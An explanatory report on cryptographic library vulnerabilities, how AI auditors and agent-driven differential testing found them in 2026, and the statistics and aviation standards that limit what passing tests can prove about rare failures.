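In early 2014 Apple fixed a flaw that had been in its devices for over a year. A duplicated line of code, "goto fail", made the program skip the last step in checking a server's signature and report success. Connections to honest servers worked normally, but a test connection with a wrong signature would have revealed the flaw.

Test vectors that could catch Java's ECDSA flaw (CVE-2022-21449) already existed. Developers had rewritten Java's elliptic-curve code from C++ into Java for version 15, released in September 2020. The new verifier did not check that both numbers in a signature were nonzero, so it accepted a signature made entirely of zeros for any message under any key. Neil Madden, then at the security company ForgeRock, found the flaw, and Oracle released a fix in April 2022.

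Wycheproof's ECDSA test vectors included signatures with zero values well before the rewrite. Either nobody ran them on the new code, or nobody acted on the failures. The ECDSA standard also lists the missing check as the first step of verification. Human experts lost this check while translating working code into another language, a job that people now often give to coding agents.

### Where most recorded vulnerabilities lie

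Individual bugs can't show which kind is most common. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) examines vulnerabilities in eight open-source cryptographic libraries written mainly in C or C++, including OpenSSL, GnuTLS and NSS. The researchers collected the 312 entries for these libraries published in the National Vulnerability Database between 2010 and 2020, and filled in missing details by hand from code repositories, mailing lists and bug trackers. The database gives most entries an error type. The researchers grouped these types into broader categories and counted an entry as cryptographic if at least one of its types was cryptographic.

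By this count, 27.2% of the vulnerabilities were cryptographic and 37.2% were memory-safety errors, such as reading or writing outside a buffer. The rest included leaks of sensitive information, poor input checking and numerical errors. Only 4% to 11% of the most severe vulnerabilities were cryptographic, depending on the scoring system.

Heartbleed, the best-known case, was a memory error. OpenSSL did not check a length supplied by the other side of the connection, so attackers could read a server's private memory. Version 1.0.1 introduced the bug in March 2012, and it became public in April 2014, when as many as 66% of websites were vulnerable. All the cryptographic algorithms in that version could have matched their published test vectors without revealing the bug.

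The researchers also measured how long vulnerabilities remained exploitable, from the release that introduced each one to the release that fixed it. The median was 4.18 years across 201 vulnerabilities in the three libraries with adequate records, and more than 12 years for NSS alone. These figures leave out bugs that nobody has found yet, and many users install fixes late, so real lifetimes are probably longer.

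The database counts can't rank the libraries by safety, because libraries differ greatly in what they report. OpenSSL had 153 entries and BoringSSL, which began as a copy of it, had one, but the researchers confirmed that BoringSSL's true number was much higher. The share of memory errors may also not carry over to agent-written code, because an agent may write in Rust, as in the SymCrypt project, and Rust rules out most of the memory errors that an agent writing C would have to avoid itself.

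The study also does not cover mistakes in programs that use these libraries. Blessing and colleagues cite a study by Lazar and colleagues, who examined 269 cryptographic vulnerabilities and found that only 17% were in the libraries. Most of the others came from applications that used a library wrongly. Test vectors for cryptographic algorithms mainly check the libraries, which contain a minority of the known problems.

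### What AI auditors found in 2026

AI systems have since found flaws that years of testing and human review had missed. *OpenSSL Security Advisory* (Mraz, 2026), published on 27 January 2026, lists twelve flaws, one of high severity, one moderate and ten low. AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing security flaws, reported all twelve, and another researcher independently reported one of them. AISLE traces the oldest to 1998 and counts three that had been in the code for at least 25 years.

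Google's OSS-Fuzz service had run fuzzers continuously on cryptographic libraries, including OpenSSL, since 2016 and had already found many bugs in them. Even so, most of the twelve bugs were memory errors or crashes in code that reads complicated file and message formats, which is the kind of code fuzzing suits best. The high-severity flaw was in a parser for encrypted messages. The parser copied a field into a fixed-size buffer without checking that it would fit, and did so before authenticating the message, so an attacker needed no key.

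Two of the low-severity flaws resemble the hash-function bugs. With certain algorithms, including ML-DSA, OpenSSL's command-line tool for signing files ignored everything after the first 16 MB of a file and still reported success. If a laptop manufacturer signed a 50 MB update with this tool, and the laptop checked it with the same tool, an attacker could change the last 34 MB unnoticed. A test that signed a file and then verified it with the same tool would have passed, but a second implementation that read the whole file would have rejected the signature.

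The other flaw was in an encryption method called OCB. It left up to 15 bytes at the end of a message unencrypted and unprotected against changes. This happened only if a program running on a processor with hardware acceleration called the low-level functions directly with a message whose length was not a multiple of 16 bytes. OpenSSL's usual interface split messages in a way that avoided the faulty code, so tests that used that interface could not reach it.

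In June, OpenSSL (2026) announced another 18 flaws and credited the discovery of eight wholly or partly to people working at or with Anthropic. Only one credit named Claude. It was for the one high-severity flaw, reported by Thai Duong, who had helped launch Wycheproof ten years earlier. The advisory doesn't show how much AI contributed to finding the other seven.

Several of the June flaws again depended on how a program called the library. One affected AES-GCM-SIV, an encryption method that attaches a 16-byte tag to each message so that the receiver can detect forgeries. If a message had no encrypted content and the receiving program skipped the decryption step, OpenSSL never calculated the expected tag. It compared the received tag with 16 zero bytes, so anyone could forge an empty message by sending a tag of all zeros. A test could include an empty message and still miss this if it called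 the functions in a different order.

Another flaw came from a typo in the code that replaces a root certificate, on which a system's trust in all its other certificates depends. The code was supposed to check the new certificate against the old root, but it used the wrong certificate, which made the check useless. A test with one forged certificate would have exposed this.

Almost all the faulty code in the two advisories was outside the FIPS module, the part of OpenSSL that NIST validates. An exception in June was a missing check in an older key-exchange method, which could let an attacker recover a private key over several exchanges.

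The maintainers' advisories are better evidence than the auditors' own announcements, because the maintainers had to reproduce each problem and write or review the fix. AISLE calls the maintainers' knowledge of the code essential for validating its findings. AISLE also has a product to sell, so it publicises its successes. Neither its announcements nor the advisories show how many flaws its system missed.

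Independent searchers have begun to find the same flaws. Only one of the 12 flaws in January had more than one independent reporter, compared with six of the 18 in June. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* lists four separate finders for one June flaw that could make a program accept forged messages. AISLE also reports that Anthropic found an OpenSSL flaw 63 days after AISLE had. Many more people were probably searching by June, which could explain the greater overlap, so it doesn't necessarily suggest that fewer easy finds remain. Attackers can also find the same flaws.

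Cloudflare's CIRCL, a library of advanced and experimental cryptography, had more errors in the cryptography itself. zkSecurity's *AI meets Cryptography 1* reports seven bugs there, all since fixed. zkSecurity audits cryptographic software and is developing an AI auditor, zkao, so it too has a commercial interest. Claude Opus 4.6, using guidance written by zkSecurity's experts, found five of the bugs, GPT-5.3 found one, and zkao found the seventh.

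One bug shows how a reasonable test can miss an arithmetic error that isn't rare at all. In threshold RSA, several people hold shares of a signing key, and a minimum number of them must cooperate to sign. To combine their contributions, the program calculates a coefficient for each person from the numbers of the shares taking part. With five people and shares 1, 3 and 5, the correct coefficient for share 1 is

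$$120 \times \frac{3 \times 5}{2 \times 4} = 120 \times \frac{15}{8} = 225$$

CIRCL did the division first and discarded the remainder, so it got $120 \times 1 = 120$. With shares 1, 2 and 3, no division leaves a remainder, so the answer is correct. A tester who took the first three shares would see the program work every time.

The most serious bug was in attribute-based encryption, which lets a sender specify who may read a message, such as "finance department and based in the USA". The program should have split the secret between the two conditions, but it gave all of it to one and nothing to the other. The pieces still added up to the right total, so everyone entitled to read a message still could. But because of how the library built these conditions, every key the system issued could unlock any message.

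The AI systems were less reliable at judging how serious the bugs were:

| Bug in CIRCL | AI's rating | Cloudflare's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding errors when dividing an RSA key into shares | Critical | Low |
| A proof could set the strength of its own check | High | Low |
| Combined signatures accepted repeated messages | Medium | High |
| A valid proof also passed for a false statement | High | Low |
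| A required shared key could be missing | Medium | Medium |
| Wrong coefficients when combining RSA signatures | High | Medium |
| Attribute-based encryption gave access to every key holder | Critical | Critical |

The AI rated four bugs higher than Cloudflare did and one lower. Cloudflare's bounty programme considers whether a bug affects the company's own services, so its ratings aren't a neutral standard. One bug let a proof set the strength of its own check, which made the proof worthless. Another company relying on that code might have rated the bug critical.

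People at zkSecurity checked each finding, worked out whether an attacker could exploit it, and handled the reports to Cloudflare. zkSecurity scanned more than 200 cryptographic projects and found over a thousand candidate bugs, and it says checking them is its biggest bottleneck. Maintainers must do this checking themselves when reports arrive unchecked. In January 2026 the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, announced the end of its bug bounty after a flood of poor AI-generated reports, even though AISLE had reported several genuine flaws to the project.

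## How much can passing tests prove about rare failures?

About one random input in $2^{32}$ triggered Go's carry bug, and one in $2^{64}$ or fewer triggered OpenSSL's. When the odds are known, as they are here, we can calculate how many random tests it would take to find the bug.

### The number of tests needed

Suppose a program gives a wrong output on a fraction $p$ of its inputs. A tester draws inputs at random and has an oracle that recognises every wrong output. Each test passes with probability $1-p$, so the probability that $n$ independent tests all pass is

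$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

To rule out a failure rate of $p$ with 95% confidence, the tester needs enough tests that a program failing at that rate would pass them all only 5% of the time. Setting $e^{-pn} = 0.05$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

| Failure rate | Passing tests needed | Time at a million a second | Time at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2^{-32}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{10}$ | just under 4 hours | 13 seconds |
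| $2^{-64}$ | $5.5 \times 10^{19}$ | 1.75 million years | 1,750 years |
| $2^{-128}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{39}$ | $3 \times 10^{25}$ years | $3 \times 10^{22}$ years |

An afternoon of random testing against a correct reference would probably have exposed Go's bug, but no amount of computing would have exposed OpenSSL's this way. Raising the confidence level takes comparatively little extra testing, since doubling the number of tests raises it from 95% to 99.75%.

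Passing a short test run proves very little about rare failures. NIST's smallest set of ML-DSA verification cases has 12 altered signatures. If these were a random sample of the bad signatures a verifier will receive, rejecting all 12 would rule out only failure rates above 22%, at 95% confidence. By the same calculation, the strongest agents in Alquwayfili's experiment, which each succeeded in four out of four attempts, could still have a failure rate as high as 53%.

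If the oracle recognises only a fraction $d$ of the wrong outputs, the number of tests needed rises to about $3/(pd)$. When an agent builds the same misreading into both its program and its expected answers, $d$ is zero for that error, and more tests won't catch it.

### A billion hours without a failure

Safety engineers usually set targets per hour of operation. The best-known target, for civil airliners, is fewer than one catastrophic failure in $10^9$ hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) defends this figure as reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The official target left out software faults, but the paper argues that a target based on a real analysis of risk has to include them.

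By the same formula, demonstrating this rate with 95% confidence takes about $3 \times 10^9$ hours of testing without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would cut that to 340 years.

Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, looked for ways around this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a $10^{-9}$ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of over a million years before its first failure.

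One possible way around this limit is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as programmers removed the first six bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because testing tends to find the bugs that cause failures most often first, so each later bug takes longer to find and removing it helps less. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

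A repair can also introduce a new fault, so hours of testing done before the repair are weaker evidence about the repaired program. Coding agents edit and rerun their programs many times, so only the tests passed by the final version count as full evidence.

Developers could also install several separately written versions and take a majority vote of their outputs. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and fail independently, at least two fail together on about three inputs in $10^{12}$. For a program that runs once a second, that is a failure probability of about $10^{-8}$ per hour. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the hourly probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. Showing that joint failures are rare enough would require testing for them directly, which takes as long as testing a single program to the same standard.

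Testing faster than real time works for some programs. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing would take only 1.3 years. A flight-control program handles ten or more inputs a second, so its testing can be sped up very little.

The laptop's signature verifier can be tested far faster than it is used. Suppose it checks one genuine update a week and a tester can run 10,000 checks a second. One failure in $10^9$ hours then means about one in six million updates. The tester needs 18 million passing tests, which take half an hour. Random testing can therefore give strong evidence that the verifier will keep accepting genuine updates, but showing that it will reject forgeries is much harder.

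### What other evidence can add

The 95% in these calculations describes the test procedure. It is not the probability that a particular program meets its target, which also depends on what was known about the program before testing. Littlewood and Strigini therefore treat the failure rate as uncertain and update a prior belief about it. For an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge and then sees $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of a further $t$ hours without one is

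$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, this observer should expect a 50% chance of another 1,000 without one, and about a 1% chance of failure in the next ten. To be 50% sure of $10^9$ further hours without a failure, the observer must first see $10^9$. Earlier knowledge about the system can shorten the wait, but almost all the confidence must then come from that knowledge. In one example, someone who will test for only 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of the system surviving a million must believe before testing that it is about that reliable.

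A good track record is one source of such belief. If a development method has succeeded in all $n$ of its previous uses, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success next time at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. That is 83% after four successes, and even after 1,000 the chance of failure is still about one in 1,000. The new job must also resemble the old ones. This condition is hard to meet for coding agents, since a new version of the model is arguably a new method.

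Arguments from the design can add more. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, consider a system with two channels, where the second might have no faults at all. Suppose the system fails only when both channels do. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the first channel fails on an input, and $q_B$ the probability that the second has any fault. If the first channel's failures are independent of whether the second has a fault, then

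$$P(\text{system fails}) \le p_A \times q_B$$

With $p_A = 10^{-4}$ and $q_B = 10^{-2}$, the bound is one in a million. It holds even if the two channels fail on the same inputs, because the argument assumes that a faulty second channel fails whenever the first does. The hard part is justifying $q_B$, which usually requires a second channel simple enough to analyse thoroughly.

Any remaining doubt about a program's reliability limits how low a failure rate can be claimed for it. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) studies what follows from an expert's claim when the expert isn't certain of it. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a program fails on at most one input in $10^9$. If the expert is wrong, the program might fail on every input, so the overall probability of failure could be just over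 1%, almost all of it due to the expert's doubt.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and concluded that it still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but the main doubt was then whether the test equipment and the oracle could be trusted. They also explained that the limit on how reliable software can be shown to be depends on the system and the evidence available, rejecting a common reading of their earlier work that no software can be shown to be better than some fixed figure such as $10^{-4}$. For example, a few lines of code that shut down a reactor may permit much stronger claims than an air traffic control network.

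### How aviation approves software anyway

Aviation authorities rely mainly on DO-178C, a guidance document on how to develop and check software, and do not demand a measured failure rate. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, DO-178C gives no guidance on reliability models because "currently available methods did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, though it states that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

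DO-178C sets stricter requirements for software whose failure would have worse consequences. Developers must write down what the software has to do and trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. For the most critical software, someone other than the developer must carry out many of the checks, and the tests must achieve *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), which means showing that every condition in every decision can affect that decision's outcome by itself.

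For example, the last step of an ML-DSA verifier should accept a signature only if the numbers in $z$ are small enough and the recomputed commitment matches. MC/DC requires three tests: one where both conditions hold, one where only the size check fails, and one where only the commitment check fails. NIST's randomly altered signatures almost never fail only the size check. With ten conditions joined by "and", MC/DC needs 11 tests, while trying every combination would take 1,024.

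However, coverage measures only the code that exists. If the programmer forgot the size check, only one condition remains, so testing one accepted and one rejected signature gives full coverage. Tracing the requirements should reveal the omission if somebody wrote the size limit down as a requirement. If an agent misread the standard while writing the requirements, the code and tests can match those requirements exactly and still be wrong.

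Coverage also doesn't measure whether tests include rare values. A routine that adds two words and loses a carry may contain no decisions, in which case a single test covers all of it, however many inputs give a wrong answer.

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini objected that aviation was demanding extreme reliability and then accepting evidence that could not establish it. Some supporters of the aviation approach have since used the same argument to defend it, saying regulators were right to certify software without figures nobody could obtain. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini replied that it is uncertain how well the recommended practices work, and complained that the industry had collected little hard evidence on this. The checks in DO-178C, the aviation software standard, give good reasons to expect fewer errors, but they can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

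### What safety bodies have said about AI-written code

The most relevant official statement of 2026 is about AI tools in general. It comes from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, in a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. *Qualification* of a tool means producing evidence that the tool itself can be trusted. EASA (2026) wrote that a tool may not need qualification if its output is "fully and independently verified", but that if people rely on the output without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

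When an agent checks its own code with its own tests, the verification is hardly independent. By this standard, either someone else has to verify the code or the agent has to be qualified.

In the United States, the FAA advised treating AI as a tool and making clear which people are responsible, in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024). JDA Solutions, a consultancy, reviewed the agency's policy in *BWB and AI* (2026). It found no FAA rule on AI-generated aircraft designs and expects that they will have to meet the existing safety requirements.

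Most of the new aviation rules cover AI that runs on board or supports operations, rather than AI that writes code. EASA's November 2025 proposal covers systems based on machine learning and, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, leaves generative AI for later. In June, EASA (2026) published draft guidance that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation. SAE G-34/EUROCAE WG-114 (2025) describes an industry standard in preparation, also for equipment that contains machine learning. A conventional flight-control program contains no machine learning even if an agent wrote it, so it falls under DO-178C instead.

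Carmakers have long used another kind of automatic programming, in which a tool translates an engineer's diagram of a control system, called a model, into code. MISRA (2025), which publishes coding guidelines for critical systems, says that similar criteria can apply to generated and handwritten code. It also describes *back-to-back testing*, which the car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, requires. The developer runs the model and the generated code on the same test cases and checks that the results are comparable. This works because the model can be run, so it can serve as an oracle. An agent usually starts from a written specification, which can't be run, so someone has to supply a separate reference program.

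More specific rules for AI tools may be coming. A draft international standard, ISO 22440, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying such tools, according to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from a workshop on open-source software in safety-critical systems.

### When an attacker chooses the input

All the calculations so far assume that test inputs are drawn from the same distribution as inputs in real use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a change of setting can break this assumption even without an attacker. An infusion pump tested on the doses common in adult wards may fail more often in a children's hospital. Its makers can study the new setting and retest the pump with the doses used there.

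The failure rate on ordinary inputs may be irrelevant when an attacker chooses the input. Because of a missing check, Java's ECDSA verification once accepted an all-zero signature for any message. On the P-256 curve, a signature consists of two 256-bit numbers, so the all-zero signature is one of $2^{512}$ possibilities. Random testing would almost certainly never have produced it, but an attacker who knew about the missing check could simply submit it. Security against an attacker depends on how much work it takes to find an input that fails, and reading the code can greatly reduce that work.

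Testing gives useful protection against attackers who can only guess inputs at random. If each guess triggers the flaw with probability $p$, an attacker who makes $N$ guesses succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, so a tester who runs many more tests than the attacker can make guesses will usually find the flaw first. But passing tests can't show that attackers have no better method than guessing, and whoever planted a flaw already knows the input that triggers it.

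### Choosing inputs where failures are likely

Testers can also find rare failures with fewer tests by favoring unusual inputs. Suppose an addition routine fails only when one particular 64-bit word is all ones. Uniform random testing needs about $5.5 \times 10^{19}$ tests to have a 95% chance of finding the error. If the tester's generator makes each word all ones one time in 16, the failure rate during testing rises to 1/16, and about 48 tests are enough. If the routine fails only when two particular words are both all ones, the number of tests needed falls from about $10^{39}$ with uniform testing to fewer than 800 with this generator.

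The developers of libsecp256k1 relied on this effect when they found OpenSSL's squaring bug. The improvement depends on guessing correctly which values cause trouble. Testing with words of all ones won't expose a routine that fails on some other, unremarkable number. The confidence formula still holds for the new mixture of inputs, but the failure rate it gives applies to that mixture and may differ from the rate in normal use.

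### Using algebra to test and correct a program

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld found a method that works for certain functions. A *self-tester* estimates how often a program is wrong, and a *self-corrector* uses the imperfect program to compute answers that are almost certainly right, even for an input chosen by an attacker. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) introduces the method.

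Take a program $P$ that should multiply by a fixed number $c$ modulo $N$, so that the correct function is $f(x) = cx \bmod N$. This function is *linear*, meaning that $f(x+y) = f(x)+f(y)$. The self-tester repeatedly picks random $x$ and $y$ and checks whether

$$P(x+y) = P(x) + P(y) \pmod N$$

This check needs no list of correct answers. Let $\delta$ be the fraction of pairs that fail it. If $\delta$ is below 2/9, then $P$ agrees with some linear function on all but at most a $2\delta$ fraction of its inputs. That function might multiply by the wrong constant, so the tester also checks at random points that $P(x+1) - P(x) = c$.

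To compute $f(x)$ for a particular $x$, the self-corrector picks a fresh random $r$ and calculates

$$P(x+r) - P(r) \pmod N$$

If both calls are right, the result is $c(x+r) - cr = cx$. Whatever $x$ is, both $r$ and $x+r$ are uniformly random, so if $P$ is wrong on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, the result is wrong with probability at most $2\varepsilon$. An attacker who chooses $x$ still can't choose the inputs that $P$ receives.

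Repeating the calculation and taking the majority answer makes errors far rarer. Three million passing linearity tests show with 95% confidence that $\delta$ is below $10^{-6}$, so $\varepsilon$ is at most $2 \times 10^{-6}$ and each corrected result is wrong with probability at most $4 \times 10^{-6}$. A majority of seven results is wrong only if at least four are wrong, which has a probability below $10^{-20}$. That is rarer than one in $2^{64}$, a rate that plain random testing would take 1,750 years to demonstrate at a billion tests a second. Each answer then takes 14 calls to the program.

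The method extends to multiplying two numbers, the kind of operation in which carry bugs occur. To protect against an attacker who chooses both $x$ and $y$, the corrector picks random $r$ and $s$ and uses the identity

$$xy = (x+r)(y+s) - (x+r)s - r(y+s) + rs \pmod N$$

Each of the four products on the right has two uniformly random factors.

These guarantees come with conditions. The function must have a suitable algebraic identity, and the program must give the same answer to the same input each time. The argument fails if the program can remember earlier calls or detect that it is being tested. The random numbers must be unpredictable, and the additions, subtractions and comparisons around the program must be correct. That surrounding code should be simpler than the program it checks, or the method helps little.

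Hash functions have no such identity, because their designers deliberately avoid this kind of structure. The method also does not find missing input checks. The arithmetic in elliptic's EdDSA code was correct, so the code would have passed every algebraic test even though the range check was missing.

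## What does comparing implementations find that fixed answers miss?

Comparing elliptic with a second EdDSA verifier could have revealed its missing range check, which algebraic checks could not have found. Elliptic would have accepted a signature with an oversized $s$, and the other verifier would have rejected it. Differential testing looks only for such disagreements, so it can use inputs for which nobody has published an answer.

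### How a comparison works

Suppose a tester compares the laptop's ML-DSA verifier with four others. The tester first generates inputs that get past the early checks, for example by signing messages with a signer that skips its own size check. Some of the resulting signatures will be correct except that a number in $z$ is too large.

The tester then gives each signature to all five verifiers and records 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". With $k$ verifiers, the verdicts on an input $x$ form a pattern:

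$$v(x) = (V_1(x), V_2(x), \dots, V_k(x))$$

The verifiers disagree if the pattern contains both ones and zeros. With $k$ verifiers there are $2^k - 2$ such patterns, or 30 for five verifiers. Grouping inputs by pattern saves the tester from examining the same disagreement thousands of times, although one bug can produce several patterns and two bugs can produce the same pattern.

Next, the tester takes an input from each group and simplifies it, removing or resetting one part at a time and keeping the change if the verifiers still disagree. The remaining parts usually point to the cause of the disagreement.

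Finally, the tester has to decide which program is wrong. If only the laptop's verifier accepts the oversized number, it is probably the one at fault. But the majority can be wrong, so the tester still has to look up the rule in the standard.

### From compilers to certificates

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes comparing C compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, at the computer maker DIGITAL. Random characters tested little beyond a compiler's error messages, so the testers generated text at seven levels of quality, up to valid programs that resembled real ones. An automatic reducer cut failing programs from 500 or 600 lines to a few, often compiling 10,000 times or more. Most of the bugs were in the compilers that DIGITAL had brought in for comparison.

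Two compilers can also give different results and both be right, because the C standard leaves some choices open. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, avoided this problem with Csmith, which generates programs that each have only one correct result. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program.

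Csmith's programs exposed bugs in two major compilers, GCC and LLVM, that the compilers' own test suites had missed. Yet adding the programs to those suites did not significantly increase the share of compiler code covered. The suites had probably run much of the faulty code already, but without the combinations of features that made it fail.

*Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations* (Brubaker, Jana and colleagues, 2014) applied the method to website certificates. The researchers broke 243,246 real certificates into parts and recombined them into 8,127,600 synthetic ones. Eight libraries disagreed in 208 ways, which the researchers traced to 15 root causes. One was an error in GnuTLS, which accepted an old type of authority certificate from anyone, when it should have accepted only those the user's machine already trusted.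 None of the real certificates triggered this error.

### Agents that search for disagreements

Generators like these take a lot of work to build, and each handles only one format. *Chai* (Villa, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to choose the inputs instead. It compares 47 libraries in eight programming languages. Thirteen check X.509 certificates, the kind websites use. Another 23 handle JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), signed strings that a website can issue when somebody logs in. The other 11 handle SAML, a format that lets users log in to one organisation's website through another organisation's login service.

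An agent starts from a valid message on which the libraries agree. It proposes changes from a fixed list, such as reordering parts of the message. Conventional software then applies the changes and encodes and signs the result, so the same proposal always produces the same bytes. The agent sees how the libraries responded and looks up similar past vulnerabilities before trying again.

Without direction, agents working in parallel would all try the same well-known attacks, so Chai assigns each one a type of change and an aim. It more often picks combinations that have produced new disagreements, but it also gives a combination more weight the longer it goes untried.

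After replaying and simplifying each disagreement, Chai sorts it into one of four classes:

- A *vulnerability* allows an attacker who can send messages, but has no signing keys, to defeat a security decision.
- A *security bug* breaks the specification but needs a more powerful attacker or an unusual setup. For example, a PHP library could accept a token meant for a different recipient, but only if a trusted signer had issued it with a malformed recipient field.
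- An *ambiguity* is a difference that the specification permits or a maintainer chose deliberately.
- A *non-actionable difference* has no consequences for security.

Researchers review the vulnerabilities, security bugs and ambiguities by hand. Chai also looks for applications that each ambiguity might make unsafe, whereas earlier studies usually stopped at the libraries. Some JWT libraries accept only one spelling of a token, while others accept several that decode to the same bytes. One open-source application cancelled tokens by putting the exact string on a blocklist, but its library accepted alternative spellings, so anyone with a cancelled token could respell it and keep using it until it expired. The library was working as its maintainers intended, so a test suite for the library would not have counted this as a failure.

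In another case, an identity service repeatedly accepted the same captured SAML message. Its library left reuse checks to the caller, and one of the service's two login routes had none.

### What Chai found

Villa and colleagues list 16 flaws in libraries, all of which they confirmed themselves. Maintainers had acknowledged the ones involving certificates. But the paper's total of "over 100 vulnerabilities" is mostly suspected flaws in applications, which the researchers were still investigating in June 2026. The agents had produced an initial demonstration of a flaw in 159 of the 300 shortlisted projects. Each report takes a person two to five hours to prepare, so reporting all 159 would take at least 318 hours.

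Chai found 147 distinct patterns of disagreement using 1,500 certificates and $52.50 worth of AI and graphics-processor time. MLCerts, the best of the older tools, found 73 after about 500,000 certificates, at roughly ten times the cost. Together, the older tools found only 15 of Chai's 147 patterns. But MLCerts found 43 that Chai missed, so it would make sense to run both. Chai also did best on JWTs and SAML, but there were few older tools to compare it with, and some of the others were simple fuzzers the researchers had set up themselves.

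Only five of the 16 library flaws involve certificates, so the 147 patterns are not a count of bugs. Chai's patterns were more useful than MLCerts's for identifying which libraries are wrong. They often showed only a few libraries accepting an input that the rest rejected, which makes those few the likely source of the error. MLCerts mostly found fairly even splits, which leave it unclear which side is right.

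Chai does not depend on one AI model. Villa and colleagues ran it with four, including the open model Kimi K2.6, and none was best on all three formats.

### Two flaws in wolfSSL

The most serious findings were in wolfSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. Two flaws made it accept certificate chains that did not lead to any authority the user trusted. While checking a chain, wolfSSL temporarily added the other side's intermediate certificates to its set of trusted issuers. It was supposed to remove any intermediate that failed to connect to a trusted root, but it used an optional label to find the certificates to remove. An intermediate without the label stayed in the set, and wolfSSL could then use it to validate an attacker's certificate. A negative test with a broken chain would have missed this problem if all the intermediates in the chain had labels.

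The second flaw involved chains longer than wolfSSL's limit, which was 100 by default. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-11999* (2026), wolfSSL could stop partway through such a chain and report success because the last link it had checked was valid.

The flaws affected only certain uses of wolfSSL, which Villa and colleagues emphasise runs in billions of devices. *CVE-2026-11310 Detail*, the first flaw's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, limits it to copies built with an OpenSSL-compatibility option, in applications that called a particular function with intermediate certificates supplied by the other side. Ordinary wolfSSL connections were not affected, but the entry rates the flaw as critical for the applications that were. The maintainers reproduced it within about 90 minutes of receiving the report, and version 5.9.2 fixed both flaws.

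Anthropic had audited wolfSSL that spring using Claude Mythos Preview. wolfSSL, the company that makes the library, reports that the audit led to eight published vulnerabilities and the release of version 5.9.1. The company's regular testing with other AI models had found none of the eight. Both flaws that Chai found were still in 5.9.1.

Villa and colleagues gave two agents the wolfSSL source to test whether they could find these flaws by reading the code. Each agent had 30 attempts, 20 with a hint. Codex, running GPT-5.5, found neither flaw. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, found the label flaw once and the long-chain flaw much more often. For the ten attempts at the long-chain flaw without a hint, the paper's table gives ten successes, but its text gives seven. Chai found the label flaw for $1.07 and the long-chain flaw for $2.05, not counting the work of building the system.

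The test favours Chai, because it uses only flaws that Chai had already found. A fairer test would include flaws that other methods found, such as the eight from the Mythos audit. No single method came close to finding all 32 vulnerabilities fixed in version 5.9.2, and wolfSSL thanks several research teams and many independent contributors for reporting them.

### Measuring what a search misses

There is no complete list of flaws in the libraries that Chai tested, so nobody can say what share it found. A better measurement is possible for PKCS#1 v1.5, an older format for RSA signatures, because a tool called Morpheus had already tested 45 implementations against a formally proven oracle. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Aiding Compliance Testing of PKCS#1-v1.5* (Kozyreva and Hoque, 2026) checked how many of Morpheus's findings a more general method could reproduce.

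In this format, the signer first builds a block of bytes, written here in hexadecimal:

$$\mathtt{00} \;\|\; \mathtt{01} \;\|\; \mathtt{FF}\ldots\mathtt{FF} \;\|\; \mathtt{00} \;\|\; T$$

The row of FF bytes is padding, and $T$ contains the hash function's identifier and the message's hash. A verifier that doesn't check this layout strictly, for example one that ignores extra bytes after $T$, may let an attacker forge signatures without the private key.

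Kozyreva and Hoque wrote out the rules for the block as a formal grammar and made 1,500 altered versions, for example by removing a field or swapping two values. A small AI model, GPT-5-nano, wrote a script for each altered version, and each script generated 20 test blocks. The researchers ran the 30,000 blocks on 48 implementations and looked for blocks that an implementation accepted but the oracle rejected.

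They reproduced 10 of the 13 kinds of violation that Morpheus had found, including all five that could allow forgery. The three they missed were minor. They also found a violation that Morpheus had not reported, in which LibTomCrypt accepted a block without the first zero byte. CryptX had the same bug because it uses LibTomCrypt internally.

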